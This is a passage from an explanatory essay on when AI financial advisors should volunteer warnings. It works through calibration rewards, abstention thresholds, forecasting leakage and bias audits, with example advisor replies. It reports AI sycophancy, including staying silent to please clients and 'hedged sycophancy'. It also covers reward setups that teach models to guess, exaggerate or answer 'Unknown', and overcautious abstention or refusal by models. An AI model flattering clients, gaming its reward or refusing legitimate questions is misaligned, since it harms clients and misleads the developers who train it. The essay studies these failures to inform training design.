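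Letting clients choose would reduce the first problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest that users pick a role for the AI: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The AI would have to justify its disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Harari and Amir suggest letting people set how much initiative an AI takes, perhaps task by task. But the people who most need a coach may well choose a concierge, so an AI in that role should still mention a probable fraud.

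### Silence that pleases the client

An advisor that withholds a warning to avoid spoiling the client's mood is being sycophantic, even if everything it says is true. Anderson and colleagues argue that training models on people's ratings of individual replies favors replies that feel good now over ones that help later. A client can rate a reply within seconds but might not learn for years that the advisor should have mentioned a risk.

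Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this tension. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations flagged for a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Even a model trained to score replies on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. The users who rate conversations may not be typical, and some may sincerely want to defer to the AI. Still, a developer that relied heavily on such ratings could end up rewarding a model for staying silent.

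For this reason, the four conditions don't include whether the client will like the remark. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a similar rule in OpenAI's Model Spec. Users can ask the model to take a particular side, but it shouldn't take one just to please them. An advisor can be gentler with an excited client, as long as it still gives the warning. The leading models already resist a client's enthusiasm fairly well when the investment is a fraud.

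An AI advisor may also withhold a warning to please a pessimistic client. Suppose a frightened client has sold all their stocks and asks which savings account pays the most. An advisor trying to please them would just name an account. If stocks earn 5 percentage points a year more than cash on average, staying out costs about $500 a year for every $10,000, and the client may never have thought about when to buy back. An advisor that would warn an overexcited buyer should also raise both points with this client.

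### Where the law draws its line

European Union law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about buying, selling or holding particular investments. A recommendation is personal if the adviser presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances, even if the client didn't ask for it. Saying that bonds usually fall less than shares is general information, but telling a client that at 70 they should move $100,000 into a particular bond fund would normally be personal advice, which a firm needs authorization to give.

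American law makes a related distinction. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that publishers of genuine newsletters, which give every reader the same impersonal advice, did not have to register as investment advisers. An AI advisor looks less like a newsletter when it asks about a client's age, debts and pension. Those questions make its advice useful, but a developer that wants to avoid regulation as an investment adviser has a reason to keep the advice vague. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Spec, lists a rule to provide information without giving regulated advice.

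In March 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, warned ordinary investors about relying on AI tools, saying that the tools can give wrong or outdated information and that publicly available ones don't have to act in the investor's best interest. Both problems remain even when the advisor doesn't name a particular fund.

### Four requests

The client with $10,000 in savings asks which S&P 500 index fund is cheapest. A good reply would be:

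> The cheapest one I found charges 0.03% a year, which is $3 on $10,000. Your broker may add a charge for each purchase, so that's worth checking. If this is all your savings, I'd keep enough in cash to cover a few months' expenses before investing the rest.

The last sentence raises a new subject, but it meets the conditions. The client may be about to invest everything they have, and keeping some cash costs little compared with having to sell shares after a crash to pay for a car repair. If the client had already mentioned an emergency fund, the advisor should leave the sentence out.

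The reply leaves out CAPE and any forecast of returns. Neither helps the client choose between funds that own the same shares, and valuations are almost useless for predicting the next year's returns. There is a stronger case for including a long-run estimate, because someone who expects 10% a year may be saving too little. But this client hasn't mentioned an expected return or a savings goal, so the advisor can wait until they do.

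A second client wants to borrow $20,000 to buy shares in one AI company, and asks how to compare two interest-only loans, the cheaper of which charges 9%. The advisor could write:

> You can compare the loans by their annual percentage rates, which include most fees. But I'd advise against borrowing for this. At 9%, you would pay $1,800 a year in interest, so the shares would have to rise by 9% in the first year for you to break even. If they halved, you would have $10,000 in shares and still owe $20,000. If you want to own some, you could buy a smaller amount with money you can afford to lose.

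Here the warning takes up most of the reply, although the client asked only about loans and may be annoyed. It is this long because the stakes are high and the advisor can work out the damage from the terms of the loan. The advisor still answers the question, since the decision belongs to the client. It doesn't say whether the company's shares are overpriced, because it probably knows no more about this than the market does. A weak argument would also be easy to dispute, and the client might then dismiss the strong one.

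A third client, who is 70, has $400,000 in a stock fund and no other investments. They withdraw $20,000 a year and want to know how to automate monthly payments. A helpful answer would be:

> You can set up automatic or systematic withdrawals of $1,667 a month in your account settings. Do you have a pension or other money to live on? If not, holding only shares is risky, because in a long slump you would have to sell far more of them to get the same income. One safeguard is to keep about three years of withdrawals, or $60,000, in cash or short-term bonds.

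Suppose shares halve, stay down for two years and then fully recover. If the retiree holds only shares, the $400,000 falls to $200,000, two years of withdrawals reduce it to $160,000, and the recovery brings it to $320,000. If $60,000 of the original $400,000 is in cash, the retiree could live on that, leave the shares alone and end up with $340,000 in shares and $20,000 in cash, or $360,000 altogether. In an average year, though, holding the cash might cost about $3,000 in lost returns.

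The advisor asks about a pension because the answer could reverse the advice. A retiree whose pension covers all their bills, and who is investing for their grandchildren, may be right to hold only stocks. The reply doesn't name a bond fund or an ideal percentage to hold in stocks, since the advisor knows too little about the client to choose either. It also doesn't mention today's high prices. The client would need a cushion at any CAPE, and mentioning prices might suggest that they could do without one when the market looks cheap.

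The fourth client simply asks, "Is this a bubble?" They have asked for an opinion, so the advisor should give one:

> It might be, but nobody can reliably tell until prices fall. Relative to profits, US stocks cost more than twice their long-run average. That's a good reason to expect lower returns over the next ten years, perhaps 5% to 7% a year by Vanguard's estimate and less by some others, but it's little help in predicting the next year. Stocks also looked expensive in 2014, and people who held on have more than quadrupled their money. I wouldn't sell because of this, but I'd make sure you could cope with losing half of what you have in stocks, which has happened twice since 2000.

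This reply includes the valuation that the advisor didn't give the first client, because this client asked about it. It doesn't give a plain yes or no, because people use "bubble" for anything from high prices to a certain crash, and many clients would take "yes" as advice to sell and "no" as a promise that prices won't fall. It also leaves out a probability, since the client hasn't said what event they have in mind. If they ask how likely stocks are to fall by 20% within a year, the advisor should start from how often that has happened and adjust very little for today's prices.

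## Training an AI advisor to warn only when it has grounds

A developer can't write out the right reply to every request, so it trains the advisor on a limited number of cases and hopes the behavior carries over to the rest. In preference training, raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they think is better. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the advisor to produce replies that the second model scores highly. The advisor learns to give the kinds of replies raters tend to pick, even when those choices are mistaken.

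### What raters reward

A rater who owns AI stocks may prefer a reply that praises a client's plan to buy more. Another may prefer "a crash is coming, and here's why" to "a crash is about 20% likely this year, compared with 11% in an average year". The first sounds more insightful, and nobody will know for a year whether it was right. A nervous rater may pick the reply that says all investments carry risk and suggests seeing a professional. That reply can't be wrong, but the client learns nothing because it applies equally to an index fund and a fraud.

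Vague caution can also be a way of agreeing with the client. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between a well-reasoned reply and an agreeable one for each of 420 prompts. One pattern in the wrong choices was "hedged sycophancy", cautious wording that avoids disagreement. For example, an exhausted worker asks whether their manager is right that working late every night is the only way to prove commitment. The hedged reply says there is "some truth" in this and suggests a middle ground. Pandey and colleagues blame training that does not separate politeness from helpfulness. This is plausible, but they tested finished models and did not compare training methods.

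Raters also can't penalize silence about a danger they haven't noticed. If neither reply mentions that a fund is unregistered, a rater who doesn't check will pick the friendlier reply. Scoring the advisor against actual outcomes avoids some of these problems.

### Scoring a probability

The squared-gap score used earlier for an overconfident expert is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is simply

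Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a crash is 20%. An advisor's average score depends on the probability it states:

| Stated probability | Score if a crash comes | Score if none comes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
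| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

An advisor gets the best average score by stating its honest probability. If the true chance is p and the advisor states q, the average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The first term reflects luck, which the advisor can't change, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

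An advisor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 investment offers are frauds. An advisor that gives every offer a 10% chance of being a fraud is calibrated, since 10% of them are, but the client can't tell which ones to avoid. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09. A second advisor gives an 80% chance to 100 of the offers, of which 80 are frauds, and a 2% chance to the other 900, of which 20 are frauds. It is about equally well calibrated, but its score is 0.036 because it separates the likely frauds from the rest.

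Crashes leave much less room for this kind of improvement. In the earlier example, where the chance of a crash was about 20% after a warning and 7% without one, a forecaster who used the signal would score 0.094, and one who said 11% every year would score 0.098. A model trained on crash forecasts could therefore do nearly as well as possible by learning only the base rate, and that wouldn't be a bad result for a client asking about next year.

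### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the developer's software adjusts it toward those that earn the highest reward. The usual reward for factual questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason about a question, answer it, analyze its own uncertainty and state a confidence. They then subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

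reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

Because the reward covers correctness as well as calibration, a model that accurately states its chance p of being right receives p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were for calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some proper scoring rules would still favor that strategy even with the reward for correctness. With the logarithmic score, the wrong answer would receive 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would average about −0.19.

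Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared it with a model trained on correctness alone, whose confidence they measured in several ways:

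| How the model was trained and its confidence measured | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only; model states its confidence | 0.37 | 50% |
| Correctness only; probability of the words in its answer | 0.36 | 72% |
| Correctness only; simple add-on estimates confidence | 0.10 | 55% |
| Correctness and calibration; model states its confidence | 0.03 | 69% |

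Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into groups with similar confidence. In the last column, 50% is no better than a coin toss. The add-on is like the advisor that says "10%" about every offer, with fairly good calibration but little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The word probabilities are better at telling right answers from wrong ones but are poorly calibrated. Of these four, only the new reward did well on both measures, with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1% of answers were right, against 63.0%). A separate model trained to judge the first one's answers came close, with a calibration error of 0.07 and 66% in the last column, but the developer has to train and run two large models.

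The reward mattered much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than silence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". When they asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

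Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and penalize mistakes accordingly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. A model with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average by answering. For answering to break even exactly when p equals t, the penalty must satisfy

t − (1 − t)L = 0, so L = t ÷ (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. This is the cost-loss rule again, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm.

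Kalai and colleagues proposed this as a way to test models. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but they still answered far too many. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored better by never answering.

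Smaller models may not use the threshold at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one point, so the models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the threshold. Calibrated restraint means voicing a judgment only when the advisor's evidence and record warrant it, and only as strongly as they warrant. A model that declines nearly everything isn't showing calibrated restraint, even if it rarely says anything false.

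Training a model to follow the threshold had also failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. A popular training algorithm samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and earn 1 point each, while the other half are wrong and incur a penalty. If the penalty is 1, the results are +1 and −1. If the penalty is 9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the results are again +1 and −1. The division removes the effect of the penalty's size, which was the only part of the reward that depended on the threshold.

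He and colleagues left out the division and shrank the largest rewards as training went on, to keep it stable. They trained on 30,000 questions and tested on eight sets of mathematics, science and factual questions. When they raised the requested accuracy from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. The model had learned to adjust to the requested accuracy, but it was still wrong almost twice as often as a client asking for 90% would expect. Their larger model came closer on most subjects, but on a test of obscure facts its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 percentage points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes the underlying limit, which is that a penalty encourages a model to use its chance of being right but doesn't supply that chance.

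Damani and colleagues' calibration reward can be derived from threshold rewards. Suppose a model states its confidence and answers whenever that is above the threshold, t. If we scale down each threshold's rewards so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, the average over all thresholds from 0% to 100% is exactly half of their reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a developer can also give some thresholds more weight. This could be useful for an advisor on fraud, since a client should act differently if the chance of fraud is 5% rather than 1%, but not if it is 70% rather than 60%.

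### Training on questions that have since resolved

A developer can ask a model about events that happened after its training text ends and score the forecasts immediately, because the outcomes are already known. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. More than 40% of the selected questions revealed the answer in their wording. Training on the uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting. After corrections and further filtering, about 52,000 questions remained.

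Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone produced poor calibration. With Damani and colleagues' reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because an unlikely guess gets almost no reward. When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right, so a guess with a 5% chance gets only 0.0025. Adding another point for a correct answer raises this to 0.0525, and doing so cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. A reward for honest confidence can therefore unintentionally teach a model to say nothing useful on hard questions.

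Their final model has 8 billion parameters. On 302 questions about May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, also trained the model to find its own evidence. It forecast 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, most of them at several dates, and could search only for articles available by each date. On later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors across all possible outcomes. Giving every outcome the same chance would score 0.771, so the model was only slightly better than that before training. On a second test, its score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. Ye and colleagues also found that dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most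 likely came true, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model trained on real events as they resolved, and its forecasts improved over eight days. This avoids a problem noted by Xu et al. (2026) in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that the answers to older questions may already be in a model's training text. But training on outcomes can make a model overconfident. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that with enough repetition, forecasts can drift toward 0% or 100%. An advisor with that tendency would turn a modest risk of a crash into a dramatic prediction, which a careless rater might also have rewarded.

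### A reward for volunteering

A model could do well on all these rewards and still bring up CAPE in every conversation about stocks. These rewards score answers to questions someone has asked, and they don't penalize "I don't know." When the client hasn't asked, a warning takes up their attention and may be a costly false alarm, but silence may let them lose their savings.

A reward for volunteering has to compare what happens to the client if the advisor speaks with what happens if it doesn't. A simple version is

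value of speaking = a × [p × S − (1 − p) × F] − A

Here p is the chance of the bad event, and a is the chance that the client acts on the warning. S is what acting saves if the event happens, and F is the loss from acting on a false alarm. A is the loss from taking up the client's attention, including the risk that they read the next warning less carefully. Silence has a value of zero, so the advisor should speak only if the result is positive.

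The table uses the earlier examples of the crash signal and the suspicious fund. It assumes that half of clients act and, as a guess, that attention costs $5:

| | "Sell, because a crash is more likely than usual" | "This fund may be a fraud" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event (p) | 19.8% | 10% |
| Saved if it happens (S) | $3,500 | $10,000 |
| Lost if it doesn't (F) | $1,000 | $200 |
| Average result for a client who acts | −$108 | +$820 |
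| Value of speaking | −$59 | +$405 |

The advisor should mention the possible fraud and leave out the crash, even though the crash is about twice as likely. The $5 cost of interrupting a client changes the decision only in close cases. If the chance of fraud were 2%, for example, acting on the warning would gain a client $4 on average, or $2 after allowing for clients who ignore it, so the warning wouldn't justify the interruption.

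This reward would probably teach a model to exaggerate. If "you will lose everything" persuades 80% of clients to avoid the fund and "there's about a 10% chance that this is a fraud" persuades half, the exaggeration is worth $246 more. The developer therefore has to keep a separate penalty for misstated probabilities, such as the Brier score. The developer also can't let the advisor supply p, because the advisor could then justify any remark by overstating the danger.

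For frauds, p can come from cases with known answers. A developer can write thousands of conversations about genuine and fraudulent funds, including many in which the client asks only about fees, and penalize the advisor when it fails to warn about a fraud. For crashes, it would be better to score warnings by their average result over the whole record, as in the table. Scoring each warning by its own result would be a mistake, because warnings to sell would have earned a large reward in 2008 and a large penalty in 2019, and the advisor would learn mostly which years the developer had picked.

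The chance that a client acts, a, is the hardest number to find. A developer could estimate it with simulated clients or from what consenting users later did, but both estimates are likely to be wrong for some people. The two warnings in the table depend little on a, because changing it alters the size of each result but not its sign, unless almost nobody acts.

### Reasons or rules

A developer could skip this arithmetic and train the advisor on a fixed rule, such as "never comment on market levels." This training is easy because software can check thousands of replies for forbidden remarks. The rule is also hard for a client to argue with.

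The alternative is to write down the reasons, as Anthropic does in much of its constitution for Claude. A document for a financial advisor might say, "Valuations are a very poor guide to the next year's returns, and clients who sell because of them usually lose money. Don't raise them unless the client's decision depends on returns over ten years or more." In one form of this training, a model compares draft replies with the document, and the developer trains the advisor on those that fit best.

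The two approaches differ most in cases nobody planned for. An advisor that has learned only the rule would refuse to say whether stocks are in a bubble when a client asks directly. It might also tell a client to wait for gold to get cheaper, since the rule was about stocks. An advisor that has learned the reason should answer the question about the bubble and be wary of giving the advice about gold.

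But reasons leave room for argument. If a client says that this boom is different because AI companies are financing one another, the advisor may find a way to justify an exception. Graders can also disagree about whether a reply fits a reason, which makes the training signal noisier. And a model may learn a crude rule anyway. The small models in Moon's tests were given a scoring rule but mostly reacted to the phrase "I abstain." When Moon trained one of them to decide by threshold, it stopped abstaining after a single line was added to its instructions. Larger models may well do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that an advisor that can repeat a reason has learned it.

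The best choice is probably to give the advisor a narrow rule, and reasons rather than rules for everything else. Clients would lose very little if the rule were "Don't tell clients to buy or sell because you expect the market to move soon", because hardly anyone has shown that they can predict such moves well. The rule would still allow useful opinions about markets, which a ban on all market opinions would not.

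### From quick questions to slow ones

Most of this training uses questions whose answers software can check within seconds, or events that resolve within months, while advice about savings often concerns the next ten years. Restraint learned this way does carry over to other kinds of questions to some extent. Damani and colleagues' model was better calibrated than the models it was compared with on six sets of questions unlike those it had trained on, and Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasting improved calibration on science and general knowledge.

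Calibration carries over imperfectly to new questions, though. The calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on new ones. Moon applied a threshold from outside the model, using confidence scores adjusted to fit one set of trivia questions. On a second set, a 75% threshold did worse than simply offering the model the chance to abstain. All of these questions had answers that a grader could check immediately, unlike a forecast of stock returns over ten years.

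There is almost no direct evidence on questions that take years to resolve. Chandak and colleagues tested forecasts of events as far off as 2028, but they could check only whether the forecasts were consistent with each other. An advisor that gives a crash a 60% chance and no crash a 40% chance is consistent but may still be far too pessimistic.

Training on quick feedback may even make a model worse at long-range forecasts. The latest news is often the best evidence about next month, so the model learns to move its estimate when a striking story appears. That habit would harm a ten-year forecast of returns, which most news should change very little.

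Even within markets, a lesson learned from one group of stocks may not hold for another. In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026) built a trading program that can follow a prediction, bet against it, or keep to a default portfolio. Using 24 stocks, they settled on betting against the predictions. On 82 other stocks, both betting against the predictions and following them did worse than holding equal amounts of each stock. The program also has an evidence gate, which moves it toward the default portfolio unless past results support a bet. In a later test on the 82 stocks, with a cap on how much money the program could risk, the account stayed within 0.16% of the default.

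An AI advisor could use a similar gate, with the base rate as its default, but its crash warnings would take much longer to judge than the program's positions, which last five trading days. Suppose an advisor warns of a crash once every three years, and crashes follow 20% of its warnings instead of the usual 11%. That difference would take about 48 warnings, or nearly 150 years, to reach twice the ordinary random variation. Until then, the gate would keep the advisor's estimate close to 11%. A developer can check thousands of fraud cases, so the gate could open for fraud warnings within weeks.

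## Checking whether an AI advisor warns at the right times

The obvious way to check an advisor's market warnings is to compare them with what the market did next. Unfortunately, this would take centuries.

### Why the market can't settle it

Suppose an advisor predicts once a year whether stocks will do better or worse than in a typical year, so a guesser is right half the time. A true hit rate of 55% would be a valuable skill. To detect it, a developer needs enough calls that a guesser would have only a 5% chance of straying so far from 50%, while the skilled advisor would have an 80% chance of passing. The number of calls is

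n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ (0.55 − 0.5)]² ≈ 780

The square roots measure how much the result of one call varies, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard multipliers for a 5% significance level and 80% power. At one call a year, the test would take about 780 years. Detecting even a 70% hit rate, which is far better than anyone has shown, would take 47 years.

American data cover only about fourteen separate decades, so a forecaster of ten-year returns would have to forecast twelve of them correctly to pass the same 5% test. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 55% would do that about one time in 60.

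Making more forecasts adds less evidence when their results are correlated. Two one-year forecasts made a month apart have eleven months in common. Results for 500 different shares are also correlated, because shares tend to rise and fall together. If that correlation is 0.3, the 500 forecasts provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. An advisor could make 780 daily forecasts in about three years, but they would test whether it can predict the next day's prices, which is a different skill from predicting a crash.

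Market outcomes alone therefore can't show whether a human or an AI is good at warning about markets. A developer has to test the abilities and habits behind a good warning, using types of questions with many known outcomes.

### Many short questions

Calibration is much quicker to check. If a well-calibrated advisor gives each of 400 unrelated events a 20% chance, there is a 95% chance that between 16% and 24% of them will happen. The events could be company losses, interest rate decisions or court rulings, most of which resolve within months.

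As with the training questions, developers can avoid even that wait by using events from after the model's training text ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can still leak. One is through the choice of questions. If a developer can score the question "Will the S&P 500 fall by 20% before 2030?" in 2026, the answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2030. A model that uses this clue will appear to be good at forecasting crashes. In one published set, at least 10% of the questions revealed their answers this way. Developers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

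Search engines leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Official training cutoffs are also unreliable. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when told that it was November 2023, the model gave the date of a summit held that month. This may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible meeting.

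Developers usually check for leaks by testing whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran a similar comparison on five leading models using only events after their cutoffs, which the models couldn't have memorized. Four of the five still did better on the earlier events, which looked like leakage. The difference arose because a model's training data is more informative about events just after its cutoff than about events a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage. The developer also needs an outside reference, such as a second model whose training ended before the events in question.

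Even a faint memory of an event can distort a test of how well an AI would have forecast it. Suppose the AI would put the chance of a crash at 20% without any memory of it, but half-remembered news raises that to 60%. If the crash happened, the squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.16, so moving the forecast halfway to the truth removes three-quarters of the error. In Zhang and Stadie's model, this leakage inflates scores most for events that surprised forecasters and received heavy coverage, which describes most crashes.

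A good average score can also hide poor warnings. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin tosses gets a better score, about 0.1 (lower is better). Frauds and crashes are rare, so a developer should score forecasts of them separately.

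### Probabilities that must fit together

Some mistakes can be caught before the outcome is known because the advisor's forecasts contradict each other. Suppose an advisor tells one client that stocks have a 15% chance of falling by a fifth within a year, and tells another that the chance is 12% within two years. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong. Or suppose it estimates the chance of a crash at 30% if interest rates rise and 10% if they don't, and the chance of a rise at 50%. The overall chance of a crash should then be 20%, so if it tells a client 11%, it contradicts its own estimates.

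*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned ten rules of this kind into automatic tests and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In 58% of cases on questions from forecasting sites, the probabilities OpenAI's o1-mini gave for an event and its opposite were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%, which add up to 110% instead of 100%.

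Some of the rules are much better indicators of forecasting accuracy than others. Models that broke the rule for conditional probabilities also tended to forecast badly on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.92. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60, and on questions written from news articles it was −0.36. Only a few models were tested, and part of the link arises because better models tend to be better at both following the rules and forecasting.

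Newer models have improved, but it is unclear by how much. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes most models' handling of related questions as largely mature. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 still broke basic rules of probability when it answered related questions separately, even with access to news searches. Yuan, Alur and colleagues trained a smaller model to read each group of forecasts, along with the reasoning behind them, and reconcile the numbers. This reduced the violations by 82% to 90% and the Brier score by 9.3%. When they left out the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. An untrained model removed every violation but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate.

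Consistency checks are more useful for identifying bad forecasters than for confirming good ones, because an advisor that answers 50% to every question would pass several of them.

### Changing one detail at a time

Paired prompts are two messages that differ in a single detail. Before running them, the developer decides what that detail should change:

| Detail changed | What may change | What should stay the same |
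|---|---|---|
| The client sounds cheerful or frightened | Tone, and how much the advisor explains | The stated chance of a crash |
| Stocks rose or fell 15% last quarter | The long-run return estimate, which should be higher after the fall | The refusal to make a timing call |
| "Is a crash coming?" or "Will stocks keep rising?" | The order of the points | The probabilities and the advice |

The second pair matters because language models tend to expect recent trends to continue. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave an early report of this in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave an open model the past twelve monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates. When the latest month's return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast for the next month was about 3.9 points higher.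 In fact, shares that have just done well tend to fall back slightly.

Telling a model to be rational hardly helps, according to earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite. Training it on subsequent outcomes did help, turning the 3.9-point rise into a 1.2-point fall at a cost of a few hundred dollars. These forecasts were for individual shares, but an advisor with the same bias about the whole market would reassure clients after a boom and warn them after a crash, much as the managers of tactical funds did in 2022.

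It isn't always obvious how a detail in a request should change the advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice, then gave the requests to GPT-5.2. When a request mentioned worries about the economy, the model recommended saving more and putting less in stocks. That may be sensible for someone who fears losing their job. But the model also recommended putting more in stocks when an identical request was labeled as coming from a man rather than a woman, which is much harder to defend. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

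A developer should also vary where the client's opinion appears in its tests. In *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), models doing financial tasks still performed fairly well when a user contradicted them, but most failed when information about the user's preferences conflicted with the right answer. An advisor might therefore keep a warning when a client says "you're wrong, stocks can't fall" but withhold it when a saved profile shows that the client likes bold investments.

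### The same client on two different days

Clients don't always describe themselves the same way twice. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used this inconsistency to test seven models from five companies in October 2026, in *Same Person, Different Advice*. They started from a survey that asked American households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The question had four answers to choose from, and in 41% of the 3,712 households where the same person responded both times, that person's answer changed.

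For 800 of these households, Bakshi and colleagues wrote a profile with the client's age, education, income and wealth in 2007. They then asked each model what share of the client's money should be in stocks, once with the 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer:

| Comparison | Average change in the recommended share in stocks |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, asked twice | 0.6 to 4.2 points |
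| First answer or second answer, all households | 10.5 to 16.3 points |
| First answer or second answer, where the two differed | 24 to 35 points |

For a client with $10,000 who gave a different answer the second time, the models would typically have moved $2,400 to $3,500. The changes were about twice as large for clients under 40 as for those aged 60 and over.

Advice should respond somewhat to a client's attitude to risk. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treated each answer as the client's true attitude plus random noise. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and income explained 21% of the variation in them. The share of a change in the answer that an advisor should believe is then

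(0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. This estimate assumes that people's attitudes hadn't really changed between the two surveys, which is doubtful because the 2008 crisis happened in between. However, the advice moved by a similar amount, 11 to 18 points, in response to answers from a laboratory study in which people rated themselves twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. If the answers were much more reliable than they appear, with a correlation of 0.8, one model's response would be about right and the others' would still be 1.3 to 1.5 times too large.

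Telling the models that the answer was unreliable created a new problem, because they then advised clients who had refused to take any risk to put 22% of their money in stocks, up from 4%. Asking the client a single clarifying question worked far better. When a client had picked the wrong answer by mistake, the question cut the average change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded fully to changes that the client confirmed. However, the clients' replies were scripted and perfectly clear, and real replies will often be less clear.

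The audit measured recommended portfolios, not warnings or what happened to clients' money, and nobody knows the right portfolio for each household. Apart from the clarifying question, it tested single messages rather than conversations. But all 77,014 requests cost only about $161, so a developer could easily repeat the audit for warnings and count how many appear with one answer and disappear with the other. An advisor that gave everyone the same advice would get a perfect score on this test, so Bakshi and colleagues also compare the change in each client's advice with the differences in advice between clients.

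### Testing silence as well as warnings

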